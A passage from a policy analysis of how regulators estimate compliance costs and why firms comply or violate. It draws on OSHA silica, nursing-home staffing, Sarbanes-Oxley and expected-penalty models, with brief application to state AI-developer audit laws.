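| Count the step from the old limit to the new one for workers above both | more than 5 |
| Allow for a new method of measuring dust | 1.7 |
| Count controls by site, not by worker | 1.3 |
| Raise the cost of monitoring, medical checks and similar duties | 1.3 |
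| Other | 2 |
| **All together** | **about 30** |

The baseline is the largest item here, but counting every overexposed worker raised the cost in OSHA's own model by only 70%. This is probably because the two questions overlap. According to URS, OSHA's model assumed that a control of a given size had the same effect at any dust level, which made the final step to 50 micrograms cheap. URS thought that the final step was the expensive one. If so, leaving it out for 81,000 workers omits a very large cost.

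The effects of the corrections also multiply. By Environomics' figures, fixing only the baseline would have raised OSHA's estimate to above $735 million, and fixing only the other problems would have raised it to about $840 million. Fixing both raises it into the billions. A large difference between two cost estimates may therefore come from several moderate disagreements, and finding one error doesn't show that the higher total is right.

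URS objected mainly to how OSHA counted equipment. To estimate how many sets of controls a job needed, OSHA usually divided the number of overexposed workers by four, assuming that one set would protect two workers on each of two shifts. Suppose that twenty small workshops each have one overexposed grinder. OSHA would budget for five ventilated workbenches, although each workshop needs its own. URS pointed out that many small sites run only one shift, and that the enclosed cab of a front-end loader holds one driver, so it can protect only two people over two shifts, not four.

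URS did not have data on individual sites either. It used a statistical distribution to estimate how overexposed workers would cluster in very small, small and large facilities. Where at most a quarter of the workers in a job were over the limit, it assumed a separate control for each overexposed worker. Where more than half were over, it assumed the employer would replace the whole system and cover everyone in that job. OSHA answered that counting by site ignores places where only a few workers need protection or where some controls already exist. The court thought the two methods could err in different directions. URS called OSHA's method "a fundamental flaw," but the correction for it in Environomics' table is only 1.3.

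The new way of measuring dust mattered more. OSHA proposed adopting an international definition of respirable dust, and URS estimated that a sampler would collect about 20% more dust under it. A workplace that used to measure 42 micrograms would then measure about 50 with no change in its air. URS assumed that workers were spread evenly between 25 and 50 micrograms, so this change alone would put 32% of them over the new limit. OSHA had not included the effect in its cost estimate. A regulator can therefore widen an operator's compliance gap by changing the test, even if the limit stays the same.

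Neither side had strong evidence on prices. OSHA's contractor relied on vendors and technical literature, which may leave out the difficulty of fitting equipment into an old plant. URS relied mainly on its own experience and on conversations with people in the industries, who knew their plants well but had a reason to expect high costs. URS's estimate was also extreme for industries of this size, as Environomics calculated that the full $6.1 billion would take 76% of their combined profits.

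OSHA treats a rule as affordable if it costs an industry less than 1% of revenue and 10% of profits, and looks more closely if the cost is higher. In the final rule, OSHA estimated that the worst-hit group of foundries would pay 5.62% of profits, so even doubling the estimate would have put it only slightly above the 10% threshold. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule without deciding whose figures were more accurate, because the law requires only a reasonable estimate supported by substantial evidence. By then, OSHA had raised its cost estimate for all sectors from $658 million a year to $1.06 billion, according to the American Action Forum's *Regulation Review*.

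The best baseline depends on what the regulator wants to know. To decide whether to adopt a rule, it should count only the costs the rule adds, excluding what operators must already spend to comply with existing rules. To predict which operators will fail to comply, it should count the full cost of moving from their present practice to compliance, because a firm has to pay all of it regardless of which rule requires it.

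The full-compliance baseline also leaves out the alternative of enforcing the old rule. Environomics estimated that bringing everyone down to the old limit of 100 micrograms would achieve $288 million of the $359 million in yearly health benefits, for less than a quarter of the cost. These benefit figures are far below OSHA's $1.2 billion, and by Environomics' own numbers even enforcing the old limit would cost nearly five times as much as the benefits were worth. It was still fair to ask whether enforcing the old limit would be better than adopting a new one, but OSHA's analysis couldn't answer that.

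The Department of Defense made a similar choice in its cybersecurity certification program, CMMC. Level 2 checks the 110 requirements that contractors with sensitive information already had to meet, so the Department put the cost of the security measures at zero. It counted only the cost of demonstrating compliance, about $118,000 over three years for a larger firm that needs an outside assessor and $105,000 for a small one. Level 3 adds 24 new requirements, and the Department did count the cost of meeting those, at $21.1 million initially and $4.1 million a year for a larger firm. The estimate therefore omits the largest part of the bill for a Level 2 contractor that had never met the old requirements. The Department had little independent evidence of how common such contractors were. It had relied mostly on contractors' own statements, and its assessors had examined 357 companies, while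 it expected about 8,350 medium and large ones to need outside certification. The program affects more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*.

### Nursing homes, where the data covered nearly every operator

URS wrote that it would ideally have modeled each facility separately. Analysts could nearly do this for American nursing homes, because the homes submit daily payroll records to the federal government, which publishes staffing data for each home.

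In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programs, published a final rule on minimum staffing in nursing homes. It required each home to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. The remaining 0.48 could come from any nursing staff. A registered nurse also had to be on site at all times. CMS phased in the requirements, with final deadlines of May 2027 for urban homes and May 2029 for rural ones.

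The clearest public count of the gap is KFF's *With Current Staffing Levels, About 1 in 5 Nursing Facilities Would Meet* (2024). KFF, a health-policy research group, compared the staffing of 14,403 homes, 97% of the total, in the summer of 2023 with the three hourly standards. Nearly 60% already provided 3.48 hours overall, but only 49% had enough hours from registered nurses, 30% had enough from aides, and 19% met all three standards. KFF couldn't test the round-the-clock requirement because payroll records show how many hours nurses worked each day but not when.

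*Staffing Mandate Analysis*, by the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL, partly tested whether homes had a registered nurse on duty around the clock. A home failed if its registered nurses worked fewer than 24 hours in total on a given day, since that could not cover the whole day even if they worked one at a time. By this test, 80% of homes would have to hire more registered nurses, and only 6% met all four requirements. The test is lenient because it counts two nurses on the same shift as if they had worked one after the other.

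AHCA/NCAL then calculated the cost of closing the gap for each home. For example, a hypothetical home with 100 residents that provides 3.20 hours of care per resident per day would be 28 hours a day short of the total standard. The calculation assumes that a full-time employee works 1,950 hours a year, so the home would need about five more people. AHCA/NCAL took the cost of a post from each home's own wage records and avoided double counting when one new nurse would help to meet two requirements. It estimated that the industry needed about 102,000 more staff, including 77,000 aides, at $6.5 billion a year, although a summary line in the same analysis gives $6.8 billion. The lower figure works out to roughly $64,000 per post, so the home in the example would pay about $330,000 a year.

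The home could also meet the standard with its present staff by reducing the number of residents to 91. AHCA/NCAL estimated that 290,000 residents might lose their places if homes complied this way and hired nobody. When a standard is a ratio, an estimate based only on hiring leaves out the option of serving fewer people, which puts the burden on customers.

CMS had estimated that the rule would cost $43 billion over ten years. The average of $4.3 billion a year is much lower than the industry's figure, mostly because it includes the early years, when few of the duties applied. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) uses the same method to break the cost down by year. From 2028, with nearly all the duties phased in, the cost is $5.8 billion a year and rising. The government's and the industry's estimates were therefore within about 10 to 15% of each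 other, whereas in the silica dispute they had differed 35-fold. Both sides used the same payroll records, and nurses' wages are easier to look up than the cost of cleaning the air in a foundry.

The notice also gives the cost of each requirement, which can be set beside the share of homes that already met it:

| Requirement | Homes already meeting it | Cost, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurse on site at all times | about 20% | $4.3 billion |
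| 3.48 nursing hours in total | nearly 60% | $17.5 billion |
| 0.55 hours from registered nurses | 49% | $12.4 billion |
| 2.45 hours from nurse aides | 30% | $20.6 billion |

The requirement that most nursing homes failed was the cheapest one to meet. A home without a nurse at night may need to cover only a few more hours, while one that lacks aides may have to hire for every shift. The number of operators that fail a requirement is therefore a poor guide to its cost, even with good data.

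KFF's figures are three-month averages, so a home with adequate average staffing can still be short of staff on Sundays. CMS assumed that such homes would rearrange their shifts, but it had little information on how much of managers' time this would take. It also generally left out the exemptions that some homes could have claimed, although counting them would have lowered the total.

The rule was repealed before anyone could check the estimates. In 2025 a federal court in Texas ruled for the American Health Care Association (AHCA), finding that the government had exceeded its legal authority. A court in Iowa also struck down the main staffing provisions that June. A law signed on July 4, 2025, barred CMS from enforcing the standards until September 30, 2034. CMS published its repeal on December 3, 2025, and restored the earlier requirement of a registered nurse for eight hours a day. Among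 its reasons, it cited the shortage of nurses and the risk that rural and tribal homes would close. The size of the gap may have contributed to this outcome, since the four out of five operators that fell short had a strong shared interest in defeating the rule.

CMS estimated that the repeal would save $55.1 billion over ten years, $12 billion more than it had said the rule would cost. It used the same data and methods for both estimates, so the increase doesn't mean it had found a larger gap. CMS moved the ten-year window forward to 2025 through 2034, which replaced a low-cost early year with a more expensive later one. The year 2034 accounts for $6.6 billion, so the move explains at most about half of the difference. CMS also restated the figures in 2024 dollars.

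The estimated savings also depend on the baseline. Congress had already passed a law blocking enforcement for nearly all of the ten years, so with that law in the baseline, the repeal would save nursing homes almost nothing before October 2034. CMS followed White House guidance that lets an agency use a baseline from before such a law, and so credited the repeal with savings that the law had already produced.

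CMS never enforced the standards, so nobody can compare the gaps measured at thousands of homes with later violations. That comparison would have been an unusually good test of whether the operators furthest from a standard before it takes effect are the ones that later violate it.

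## How accurate the estimates have proved

Most cost estimates go unchecked, even for rules that last longer than the nursing-home standards did. Agencies have little to gain from checking, since the work costs money and the result may embarrass them, so independent researchers do most of it. The best-known attempt, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), compared agencies' forecasts for 25 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with their actual costs.

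The economists searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both an agency's cost estimate and a detailed later study. Some experts were sure such evidence existed for a particular rule, but the economists couldn't find it. The final list has 18 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and OSHA, four from California and three from other countries. It isn't a random sample, since eight of the rules use market incentives such as tradable pollution permits, which are rare in regulation but leave a public record of prices.

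An estimate counted as accurate if the later cost fell within its stated error bounds or within 25% of a single figure. Harrington and colleagues applied this test to three quantities:

| Agency's estimate of | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction achieved | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but the table and rule-by-rule appendix show two, plus six rules the economists couldn't judge. The journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules and finds that total costs were overestimated for 14 and underestimated for three, which is closer to the table's two than to the abstract's six.

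State and foreign agencies made six of the twelve overestimates of unit cost. EPA and OSHA made the other six, but they also underestimated the unit cost of six different rules.

### Why total and unit costs diverge

Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to cut 75 units of pollution each, at $200,000 per plant. It forecasts a total cost of $20 million for 7,500 units, or about $2,667 per unit. If 40 of the plants turn out to be clean already, only 60 have to act, and they spend $12 million to cut 4,500 units. The forecast of total cost was two-thirds too high, but the forecast of cost per unit was correct. The figures would be the same if those 40 plants were dirty and ignored the rule. In both cases, the total cost and the reduction in pollution are lower than forecast.

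The sample includes cases of both baseline error and incomplete compliance. OSHA made a baseline error when it overestimated how many workers its cotton-dust rule would affect. It underestimated the unit cost of its 1976 coke-oven standard, but the industry still spent far less than forecast, mainly because many employers didn't fully comply. Employers met the 1978 lead standard largely with protective gear for workers, although OSHA had expected them to clean the air. Lead levels were still above the limit in 1994.

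A low total is therefore poor evidence that a rule was easy to meet. Unit cost is a better guide to which operators will struggle, and agencies have not tended to overestimate it. Even an accurate total can hide large errors for particular operators. Ontario's estimate for a water-pollution rule covering nine industries was about right overall, but the estimates for individual industries varied widely in accuracy.

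Harrington and colleagues found other reasons why estimates of total cost run high. Agencies often soften a rule late in the process without redoing the estimate. Some deliberately estimate the maximum cost, because a court may ask whether industry can afford the rule. Complaints also push estimates up, since companies protest when an estimate is too low, as they did over silica, but nobody has much reason to protest when it is too high.

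### Simpson's objection

In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011), then an economist at the EPA, argues that these counts don't show that regulators are biased, because an unbiased forecast can be too high most of the time if most rules turn out fairly cheap and a few turn out very expensive.

In a hypothetical example, an agency forecasts that ten rules will cost $100 million each. Eight cost $70 million and two cost $220 million. The total is $1 billion, as forecast, so the agency has no overall bias. But eight of its forecasts count as overestimates under the 25% test, and two count as underestimates.

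Averaging the ratio of forecast to outcome is misleading too. The ratio is 100/70, or 1.43, for the eight cheap rules and 100/220, or 0.45, for the two expensive ones. The average is 1.23, which makes the agency seem to overestimate by 23%. This can happen even without skew. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, a forecast of $100 million is right on average, yet the ratio is either 2 or ⅔, and its average is 1⅓. An outcome below the forecast raises the ratio more than an outcome the same amount above the forecast lowers it.

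The distribution of total costs is likely to be skewed, with a long upper tail, because a total is a unit cost multiplied by a number of units. Both are uncertain, and when both are high, the product is very high.

Simpson proposed a better test, which fits a line through the pairs of estimates:

later cost = α + β × forecast

If forecasts are unbiased, α should be zero and β should be one. Simpson got −0.09 and 0.95, neither statistically distinguishable from those values. But the test is weak. Only 18 rules had usable figures for both costs, and eight of them were Dutch and only one was from the EPA. With so few rules, the data would also fit a β of about 0.8.

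Skew doesn't explain Harrington's results very well either. A few large overruns would have to balance the many savings, but the two rules in that sample whose costs were underestimated were both comparatively small (a pesticide ban and a standard for powered work platforms). Some bias in the estimates of total cost seems likelier, at least for the rules in the sample. But a few rules are very expensive, and a sample of 25 could easily miss them.

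The size of the errors troubled Simpson more than their direction. Among the 18 rules, the ratio of forecast to actual cost ranged from 0.207 to 11.2, so one rule cost nearly five times its estimate and another cost about an eleventh of its estimate.

### What causes the errors

In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) reviewed 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules issued between 1979 and 2010 to look for the causes of inaccurate cost estimates. For ten of the rules, companies complied differently than the EPA had expected. The EPA had the baseline wrong for eight rules and gave too little weight to new technology for six. The estimates for most of the rules had more than one problem.

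Estimates that only price the equipment needed to comply can fail because they don't account for companies changing their behavior in response to a rule. The EPA expected railroads to rebuild most of their existing long-distance locomotives to a new emissions standard within ten years, because railroads had always rebuilt engines on a regular schedule. They rebuilt only 6%, and may have deliberately put off the work and accepted higher running costs. Some paper mills responded to a rule on bleaching by cutting production of bleached paper.

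New technology tends to make cost estimates too high. When the EPA estimated the cost of limiting arsenic in drinking water, it left out an iron-based filter because it was still in pilot trials, but many water systems then used it. Scrubbers at coal-fired power stations removed about 95% of the sulfur dioxide, according to Harrington and colleagues, while the forecasts had assumed 80 to 85%.

The counts by Fraas and colleagues show where estimates go wrong much more reliably than they show how large the errors are. Few of the 28 studies measured a rule's total cost, and eleven were about the same program, the trading of sulfur dioxide permits.

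### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Cost estimates for the closest precedent to an AI audit requirement, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, were far too low. Congress passed the act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a public company's management to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, such as checks on who can approve a payment. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment.

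The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, forecast an average cost of $91,000 per company per year over three years in its final rule (Federal Register, 2003). The SEC assumed that most of the cost would fall by 75% after the first year, which implies roughly $180,000 in year one. The forecast excludes the auditor's attestation because another body had yet to set the standards for it.

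Later surveys found much higher costs. *No joy as SOX costs more than estimated* (iTnews) reports an early survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers. The SEC's economists ran a larger survey (SEC, 2009) to see whether reforms in 2007 had reduced compliance costs.

| Source | Companies | Auditor's attestation | Mean yearly cost | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
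| SEC forecast, 2003 | All | Left out | $91,000 | – |
| Financial Executives International | 217, with average revenue of $5 billion | Included | $4.36 million | – |
| SEC survey, before 2007 reforms | Subject to both parts | Included | $2.87 million | $1.19 million |
| SEC survey, after reforms | Subject to both parts | Included | $2.33 million | $1.04 million |
| SEC survey, after reforms | Subject to 404(a) only, mostly small | None required | $336,000 | $162,000 |

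The early survey's average cost is about 24 times the SEC's implied first-year forecast, but that comparison overstates the SEC's error because the surveyed companies were far larger than average and their figure includes auditors' fees.

The SEC's own survey allows a fairer comparison. Among companies subject to both parts, the auditor accounted for about $650,000 of the $2.33 million, leaving roughly $1.7 million for management's part. About 1,700 such companies responded, so together they spent some $2.9 billion on management's part. The SEC had forecast $1.24 billion for all of the roughly 13,600 companies under the rule. About 35% of invited companies responded to the survey. If that rate holds for this group and the respondents were typical, the whole group spent around $8 billion, more than six times the forecast.

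The error came from underestimating hours, not wages. The SEC had expected each annual report to take an average of 383 hours of work, and companies needed many more. The forecast priced staff time at $200 an hour, while the 2009 survey used $121.

Part of the reason was probably that the SEC's baseline assumed full compliance with existing law. An earlier law required companies to keep adequate internal controls, and the SEC expected this to hold down the cost of the new rule. The SEC's later study suggests that some companies had neglected those controls and paid for "deferred maintenance" once they had to report on them.

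Eight commenters had told the SEC that its original estimate was far too low, and Intel said it was too low by a factor of at least 100. The SEC raised the figure, but few of the critics offered numbers of their own, and none of those numbers applied to companies of every size. Companies in the early survey also underestimated their own costs. They had expected to spend $3.14 million on average and spent 39% more. Operators who measure their own gaps can be too optimistic even when they aren't trying to impress a regulator.

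Costs fell later, though much less steeply than the SEC had assumed. In 2007 the SEC gave managers guidance on the assessment and approved a new auditing standard. The mean cost for companies subject to both parts fell by 19%, and they expected it to fall further, to $2.03 million, the next year. Experience also helped reduce costs. Companies in their second year under section 404(b) paid significantly less after the reforms than second-year companies had before, but those complying for the first time showed no clear saving. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit office of Congress, still finds that larger companies pay more in dollars but less in proportion to their assets. It also notes that the costs are hard to separate from a company's other spending.

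### How wide the error range should be

A margin of 25% either way is too narrow for estimates of total cost, since only five of the 19 that Harrington and colleagues could judge fell within it. A 2005 White House review of 40 rules, summarized by Simpson, found 12 estimates accurate, 16 too high and 12 too low. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, compared estimated and actual costs for eight more federal rules and found six estimates too high, two too low and none accurate.

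For a familiar kind of rule in an industry with good data, a range from half the estimate to double is a reasonable start, though some costs will fall outside it. Making vinyl chloride plants safer cost only 20 to 25% of what OSHA had predicted. For a new kind of duty, particularly one whose detailed standards don't exist yet, the upper end should be at least five times the estimate, and the cost of complying with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably exceeded even that. An estimate of $2 million per company would then mean a range of $1 million to $10 million.

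The kind of rule helps to decide which end of the range deserves more weight. Agencies tend to overestimate costs when firms can choose how to comply, because firms find cheaper methods than the agency thought of. They did so for seven of the eight market-based rules in Harrington's sample. Five of the six overestimates Morgenstern found were for household appliance efficiency standards, where technology was improving anyway.

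Underestimates are more likely when a rule depends on technology or suppliers that don't exist yet. In setting its 2010 renewable-fuel standard, the EPA assumed that advanced biofuels and the pumps to sell them would be available on time. In 2013, the price of the credits fuel companies used to comply was up to 1,400% above the EPA's cost estimate, according to the study Morgenstern cites. The price is an upper limit on the true cost and probably included some speculation, but the mean and median prices were also well above the forecast.

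Agencies also tend to miss start-up costs and the cost of fixing long-neglected problems, as the SEC did with section 404. Like section 404, the state AI laws consist mostly of duties to assess and report, so the range around an estimate of their cost should extend further above the estimate than below it.

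## Why a costly gap leads firms not to comply

A regulator that knew each operator's exact cost gap still couldn't tell which operators would close it, because some will find it cheaper to risk a fine. Economists describe that choice with a model that goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders need no unusual motives, because the costs and benefits they face differ from everyone else's.

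### The expected-penalty model

A firm that breaks a safety rule gains the money it would have spent on closing its gap. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on enforcement, gives the standard version of the model. Firm i complies if

cᵢ ≤ p × D

Firm i complies if cᵢ ≤ p × D, where cᵢ is what the firm would pay each year to close its gap, p is the chance that an inspector catches the gap that year, and D is the fine. The expected penalty is p × D. If F(x) is the share of firms whose gap costs no more than x a year to close, then the share that complies is F(p × D).

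In the earlier staffing example, each of the five plants needs ten trained staff at $100,000 a post. With a 30% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $300,000, and at 60% it is $600,000.

| Trained staff now | Cost of reaching 10 | 30% chance of fine | 60% chance of fine | Cost of reaching 12 | 30% chance of fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0 | Complies | Complies | $200,000 | Complies |
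| 9 | $100,000 | Complies | Complies | $300,000 | Complies |
| 8 | $200,000 | Complies | Complies | $400,000 | Violates |
| 5 | $500,000 | Violates | Complies | $700,000 | Violates |
| 2 | $800,000 | Violates | Violates | $1 million | Violates |
| **Plants complying** | | **3** | **4** | | **2** |

Doubling the chance of a fine brings only one more plant into compliance, because only one has a gap that would cost between $300,000 and $600,000 to close. To predict what extra inspectors would achieve, a regulator therefore needs to know how many firms have gaps that would cost more to close than the old expected fine but less than the new one.

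In this model, doubling the fine deters violations as much as doubling the chance of catching a violator, and it costs the government much less. According to Becker, though, people with experience of the courts generally think the chance of conviction matters more. Heyes notes that fines are limited by legal caps, political resistance to punishments that look capricious, and what the firm can pay. Some American corporations have put their most hazardous work into subsidiaries with few assets, which reduces their maximum loss.

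California, for example, caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a duty cost a developer $3 million a year and skipping it counted as one violation, the fine alone would not make compliance worthwhile, even if the state caught every violator.

### When a stricter standard backfires

In the last column of the table, the standard rises to 12 staff and enforcement stays the same. Closing the gap now costs every plant $200,000 more. The plant with eight staff would have hired two people under the old standard, but now the fine is cheaper than complying, so it hires nobody.

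This effect underlies a well-known 1979 result by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones, 1989) summarizes the result as showing that an agency that can't afford full enforcement should usually choose a less strict standard than it would if everyone obeyed.

However, a lower compliance rate doesn't always mean less safety. The next table shows how many people are hired by plants that comply, assuming that plants that give up on complying keep their current staff. The chance of a fine is 30% throughout.

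| Required staff | Plants complying | People hired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 13 | 1 | 3 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 |

A standard of 12 has worse compliance than a standard of 10 but puts two more trained people to work. The most productive standard is 11, and at 14 the rule achieves nothing. If the chance of a fine were 60%, 14 would be the best choice, with three plants hiring 15 people in total. *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption* (Immordino and Pagano, 2003) makes the general point that stricter laws need more costly enforcement, so the best standard depends on how much enforcement a government can afford.

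### Flat fines and proportional fines

All of this assumes that the fine is flat, meaning it is the same whether a plant lacks one person or eight. The plant with two staff faces an expected penalty of $300,000 whether it hires nobody or seven people. If it is going to miss the standard anyway, it has no reason to close part of its gap.

If plants are instead fined $400,000 for each vacant post, with a 30% chance of paying, each vacancy costs $120,000 in expected fines, while filling it costs $100,000. All five plants would then fill every post, including the plant that needs eight people. At $300,000 per post, the expected fine is only $90,000, so no plant would hire anyone.

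That all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that every post costs the same. If the plant with two staff instead had to recruit from farther and farther away, its first new employee might cost $100,000, the second $110,000, the third $120,000, and so on. With an expected fine of $120,000 per vacancy, it would hire three people. Harford (1987) derives the same rule for pollution in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*. When the fine is proportional to the excess pollution, a firm cleans up until removing another unit would cost as much as the fine it avoids.

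Raising the standard from 10 to 12 doesn't change that calculation. The plant still hires three people but pays the penalty for two more vacancies. Jones therefore objects that Viscusi and Zeckhauser's advice depends on the shape of the penalty. The example supports this objection, since the plant no longer gives up when the standard rises.

The danger returns if firms can pay to fight fines. Heyes describes a model by the economist Kambhu in which a firm can either improve its practice or pay lawyers to reduce what it owes. Suppose lawyers charge the plant $300,000 a year and cut any fine by 30%. That lowers the expected fine per vacancy to $84,000, so a plant that retains them has no reason to fill its vacancies.

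| Required staff | Total cost of hiring three people | Total cost of using lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $330,000 in pay + $600,000 in expected fines = $930,000 | $300,000 in fees + $672,000 in expected fines = $972,000 |
| 12 | $330,000 in pay + $840,000 in expected fines = $1.17 million | $300,000 in fees + $840,000 in expected fines = $1.14 million |

Under the standard of 10, the plant hires three people. Under the stricter standard, it owes more in fines, so the lawyers become worth their fee and it hires no one. It is unclear how often this happens, but companies with large legal budgets are best able to do it.

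Fines can also grow with time. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, which gives a developer that has missed the deadline a reason to file sooner. But that amount is too small to matter much to a company with $500 million in revenue.

### Why firms comply when fines are small

The most common objection to the model is that it predicts far too little compliance. *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1986) reports that OSHA's fines averaged $57 per violation in the early 1980s and that a typical inspection found fewer than two violations. The average enterprise could expect an inspection less than once in two hundred years, so its expected fine was less than a dollar a year. Inspectors favored larger workplaces, but even so they visited the average worker's site only once every 34 years.

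Environmental fines were hardly more frightening. Heyes reports that in an average year Connecticut knew of about 800 air-pollution violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221, which works out to less than $6 per known violation. Yet American pulp and paper mills complied about 75% of the time between 1982 and 1985, according to a study described by Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*. Economists call this combination of rare inspections, tiny fines and high compliance the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who set it out in 1988. (This is the same Harrington who compared forecast and actual costs.)

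Harrington's own answer extends the model over time. Suppose running a filter costs a factory $120,000 a year, the maximum fine is $100,000, and an inspector comes every year. If every violation brought the fine, the factory would pay it each year and never run the filter. Now suppose the regulator forgives a factory that passed its last inspection and fines only one that failed. The factory can leave the filter off in the first year for free, run it in the second to regain its good standing, and then repeat the cycle. It would then comply half the time, never pay a fine, and spend $120,000 every two years, compared with nearly $200,000 if it always left the filter off.

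In *Regulatory dealing* (1999), Heyes and Rickman suggest that an agency enforcing several rules may tolerate a firm's violations of some in return for compliance with others. If two rules each cost a firm $15 million to meet and the fine for breaking each is $10 million, the firm will break both and pay $20 million. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will accept, because complying costs $5 million less than paying both fines.

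There is good evidence that escalation matters. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that without escalation, pollution damage from the plants they modeled would rise by 164% if fines stayed at the same level. But Harrington's model is probably too simple. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested it in a laboratory by moving participants between a lenient group and a strict one, and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumption that all firms are identical and the regulator knows their costs. That is a serious weakness when studying cost gaps, because they are differences between firms.

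Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, doubt that there is much of a paradox in firms complying when enforcement seems weak. In Norway, inspectors visited the larger polluters about once every 27 months and the authorities rarely punished the violations they found, yet serious violations were uncommon. Most of the puzzle disappears when the violations are separated by type. Minor ones, which brought only mild sanctions, were common, while the rare serious ones carried a credible threat of harsh punishment, with a legal maximum of 15 years in prison. The regulator usually began with a warning letter and took further steps against firms that ignored it. The average fine is therefore a poor measure of what a firm risks by defying such a regulator.

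High compliance rates are also suspect, because agencies usually count a firm as compliant until someone shows otherwise. According to Cohen, when Congress's audit office checked 921 supposedly compliant American pollution sources in 1979, it found that only 200 complied. Heyes gives a lower figure, 3%, for a report by the same office in the same year. Nyborg and Telle add that nobody can demonstrate the paradox without knowing what compliance costs, and reliable figures are scarce. If a rule costs a firm almost nothing, even a tiny fine is enough to make it comply.

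Other researchers think the model leaves out most of what firms care about. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, list several reasons besides inspections to make a workplace safe, such as lawsuits, insurance premiums, staff turnover and reputation. These costs can far exceed the fines. Viscusi estimated that American employers paid $69 billion a year in extra wages for dangerous work, compared with about $6 million in OSHA penalties.

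Some managers also comply because they think it right, and others because they overestimate the risk of getting caught. Cohen cites a survey in which small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimated their chance of being inspected. *Building Better Compliance* notes that a popular rule of thumb from the American politician Chester Bowles was never based on systematic research. The rule holds that 20% of firms will always comply, 5% will try to evade and the other 75% will comply if they think the 5% will get caught.

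Defenders of the model reply that all these things belong on the right-hand side of the inequality, next to the fine:

cᵢ ≤ p × D + Lᵢ

Lᵢ is anything else firm i expects to lose by violating the rule. If the plant with five staff would also lose a contract worth $250,000 a year, the most it would pay to comply rises from $300,000 to $550,000, and it hires the five people it lacks. Lᵢ can even include a sense of duty, counted as the discomfort of breaking the law.

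The reply works well for contracts, insurance and liability, because an analyst can estimate those losses in advance. It is much weaker for duty and reputation. An analyst who infers Lᵢ from the fact that a firm complied can explain any behavior afterwards but can't predict it. For frontier AI developers, Lᵢ may well be larger than the fine, since their customers include governments and large companies, but nobody has measured it.

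### Firms that cannot comply in time

Some firms are willing to pay to comply but can't do so by the deadline, which the model misses because it treats noncompliance as a choice. Suppose all five plants decide to comply and need 16 trained people between them, but the only college that trains them produces six graduates a year. Hiring enough people would take the industry almost three years, however large the fine. Raising the fine in the first year would only make the plants bid against one another for the same six graduates.

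Burby and Paterson, whose work Cohen summarizes, separate a firm's "commitment" to comply from its "capacity," meaning its knowledge of the rules and the technology. Cohen adds the financial ability to comply. Mendeloff and colleagues quote a similar list of conditions that must be met before incentives can work, including technical ability and an understanding of the rules. Nursing homes facing a shortage of nurses and European companies waiting for late technical standards both lacked the capacity to comply. Frontier developers subject to the Illinois audit duty could face the same problem in 2028 if few firms know how to audit them.

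Ignorance of a rule is another form of incapacity. When the United States first required certain factories to report their toxic emissions, many failed to do so, and Cohen describes a study by Brehm and Hamilton that tried to find out why. They reasoned that factories already holding other environmental permits were more likely to have heard of the new duty, and that factories with earlier violations were more likely to be evading it. They found considerable support for ignorance as an explanation and some evidence of evasion. Ignorance is unlikely to explain noncompliance by a large AI company that lobbied over the law in question, but it may explain lapses by a smaller developer that has just crossed the computing threshold.

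A firm that is unwilling to comply needs a larger expected penalty, while one that is unable to comply needs time, information or a larger supply of trained people. The two are hard to tell apart because an unwilling firm has a reason to look unable. Cohen describes a theory that regulators are more lenient with a plant when compliance would be very expensive or might close it, because its workers and neighbors will protest. If that theory is right, firms can benefit from claiming hardship. A regulator can ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as signed equipment orders or job offers that candidates turned down.

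Some violations are unintended but avoidable. Cohen argues that many environmental violations at large public companies probably come from careless or idle employees rather than company policy. A plant may break the rule even when headquarters has paid in full for compliance.

### Compliance on paper

A firm can also change its documents without changing its practices. The plant with two trained staff could send eight of its current workers on a half-day course for $2,000 each and call them safety officers. That would cost $16,000, while hiring eight properly trained people would cost $800,000.

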